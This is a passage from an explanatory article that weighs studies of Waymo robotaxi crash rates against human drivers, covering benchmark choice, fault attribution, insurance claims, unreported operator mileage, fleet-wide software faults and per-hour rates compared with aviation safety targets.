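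The study also found no improvement for cyclists. Waymo cars were in three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict. Waymo's larger record has nine injury crashes with cyclists instead of the expected 65, so the study probably found no improvement because its sample was small.

### The San Francisco gap

In San Francisco, Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh's team found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Much of this difference comes from the human crash rates used for comparison. Waymo's human benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in Teoh's data is 1.27, less than a fifth of that.

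Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time. If those streets are several times as dangerous, the wider area is too easy to drive in to be a fair benchmark.

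Police records may also leave out more minor crashes in San Francisco than elsewhere. In Teoh's data, 53% of human drivers' crashes there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Missing records seem a more likely explanation than fewer minor crashes. Arizona's damage threshold for reporting was also lower, at $300 compared with California's $1,000. For injury crashes alone, the reduction in San Francisco was 76%, though this is based on five Waymo crashes.

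The mileage estimates are also uncertain. The federal estimate of miles driven by humans in the San Francisco area rose by 29% in 2024, possibly because of a data error or a change in reporting. If mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, the human crash rate for 2024 would have been 2.6 per million miles instead of 2.0, and Waymo's rate would have been 46% lower than the human rate instead of 31% lower. Teoh and colleagues report that such problems did not substantively affect their overall conclusions.

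### Who caused the crashes

All these rates include crashes in which a robotaxi was hit while stationary. Teoh's team judged that Waymo's car was the main cause of 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly of another 5. If human drivers are the main cause of half the crashes they are in, Waymo's cars would be the main cause of crashes at a rate 90% to 95% lower than human drivers.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, someone else ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind.

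Both reviews depend on descriptions that the operators wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify such descriptions and found signs of bias. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only 7 that way, even though it was instructed to rely only on the points of contact. Human readers may be less influenced by the operator's wording, but they work from the same text.

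Jang's own analysis avoids this problem by using the recorded points of contact. In rear-end crashes, human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they are hit. Among fairly serious crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. This ratio would make robotaxis look better than they are if they brake abruptly and so get hit more often. Jang found no sign of this, since driverless cars in rear-end crashes had not stopped more often than human-driven ones.

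A robotaxi may have done something wrong even when another vehicle hits it, and it can contribute to a crash without touching anyone. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't equipped to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver who tried to go around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this because it counts only those in which something touches the Waymo. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is consistent, but it excludes any harm that robotaxis cause without contact by stopping in the wrong place.

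### Empty cars, easy roads and the choice of human driver

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in Teoh's study were empty. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of those with human drivers and 28% of those with driverless cars. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted, so Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. But empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's record, because Waymo says its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and it also had 82% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers.

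Critics also object that robotaxis drive on easier roads. Analysts warn that the cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Almost half of Waymo's crashes in Teoh's study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Leaving freeways out of both records removes some of this difference, and Waymo's weighting by location removes more. The data don't show how the cars would perform in snow, because none of the five areas gets much.

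Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, so their crash record measures the software and staff combined. It doesn't show how often the software would have failed without that help.

The comparison may depend most on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that beating the average is not enough. Nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because there are no good figures for how many miles they drive. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 64% compared with them, instead of 82% compared with the average.

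A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows why it matters which human driver a robotaxi is compared with. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school, and a Waymo hit the child, causing minor injuries. According to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, a Ukrainian news report, the car had braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph, and Waymo estimated that a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But a cautious driver might already have been going more slowly. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school area.

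### Insurance claims

Insurance records avoid some of these problems, because people file claims whether or not the police write a report. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from the insurer of the vehicle they hold responsible. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers.

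The second study covered 25.3 million miles and also compared Waymo with newer cars, which often have automatic braking and other safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results:

| Claims | Compared with all human-driven cars | Compared with newer human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer (0.9 powers of ten) | 86% fewer (0.9) |
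| Injury | 92% fewer (1.1) | 90% fewer (1.0) |

Newer cars therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims reflect fault more closely than crash counts do, which may be why the reductions are larger than in Teoh's study. These studies are not independent of Waymo, but they agree with the studies based on police data, so it is less likely that one faulty data source produced the result.

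### Operators that do not publish their mileage

Waymo's figures are a poor guide to other companies' crash rates. Teoh's team counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, but didn't know how far those cars had driven. Cruise's crash rate was half the study's human average if the cars had driven 20 million miles, and 2.5 times that average if they had driven 4 million.

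Chen and Shladover's earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared part of Cruise's driverless mileage in San Francisco, about 750,000 miles, with human Uber driving there. Cruise had significantly more crashes per mile than the human drivers, while Waymo had fewer over about a million miles.

Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Another vehicle had knocked her into the car's path. Cruise later settled with NHTSA over its failure to report the crash fully. Every study that relies on operators' crash reports assumes that those reports are honest.

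IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that companies other than Waymo do not volunteer their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Amazon's Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in Teoh's data, but none of its reports listed the car as driverless. Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after Teoh's study period. Chinese companies such as Baidu run most of their robotaxis in China, where the US reporting rules don't apply.

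Jang compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, so the method needs no mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, as do crashes in which one car turns across another's path. The comparison cannot show whether an operator's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo also accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, even under Jang's broader definition of "driverless".

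### Faults that the whole fleet shares

A fault in robotaxi software affects every car that runs it and may recur wherever the same situation arises, whereas a bad human driver endangers the people around one car. NHTSA set up its crash reports mainly to find such defects and enforce recalls. A recall for a software fault usually means sending a corrected version to the whole fleet.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA investigated, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry after reports of about 20 cases in Austin, according to bzh.life. Even 20 violations may add nothing to the crash rate, because driving past a stopped bus usually hurts nobody, but a car could hit a child if one is crossing.

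In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. NHTSA's data showed no Waymo crashes connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the crash rate there did not reveal this fault.

A long-run average can hide even a fault that causes crashes. Suppose a bad update caused five serious crashes over the next 50 million miles. Waymo's serious-crash rate over those miles would be only about 53% lower than the human rate, but its published comparison, which combines all software versions since the service began, would still show an 88% reduction. Waymo combines the versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group for statistical comparisons.

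### Serious crashes per hour

Comparing Waymo's record with safety-engineering targets requires converting its crash rate per mile to a rate per hour. At an average of 30 mph, 271.3 million miles is about 9 million hours. Three serious crashes is therefore one every 3 million hours, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with a 95% interval from about 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. The human benchmark is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one serious crash every 156,000 hours. If the average speed is 15 mph, both rates per hour are half as high.

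At 30 mph, Waymo's rate is about 330 times the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 2.5 powers of ten higher. But the airliner target applies to a single type of catastrophic failure, while Waymo's rate covers crashes from any cause, including other people's driving and mechanical faults. It also counts serious injuries, most of which are not fatal. In an earlier review of 45 serious crashes, Understanding AI found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because of its software.

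A closer comparison is with the total rate of severe airliner accidents that British regulators used in the 1960s, about one per million flight hours. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is a third of that, although a severe airliner accident can kill far more people.

Counting only the crashes that Waymo's system caused would lower the rate, but not to near 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the system caused one of the three crashes, the rate would be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the airliner target. If it caused none, the 95% upper bound would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour by the rule of three, because the fleet has driven for only 9 million hours.
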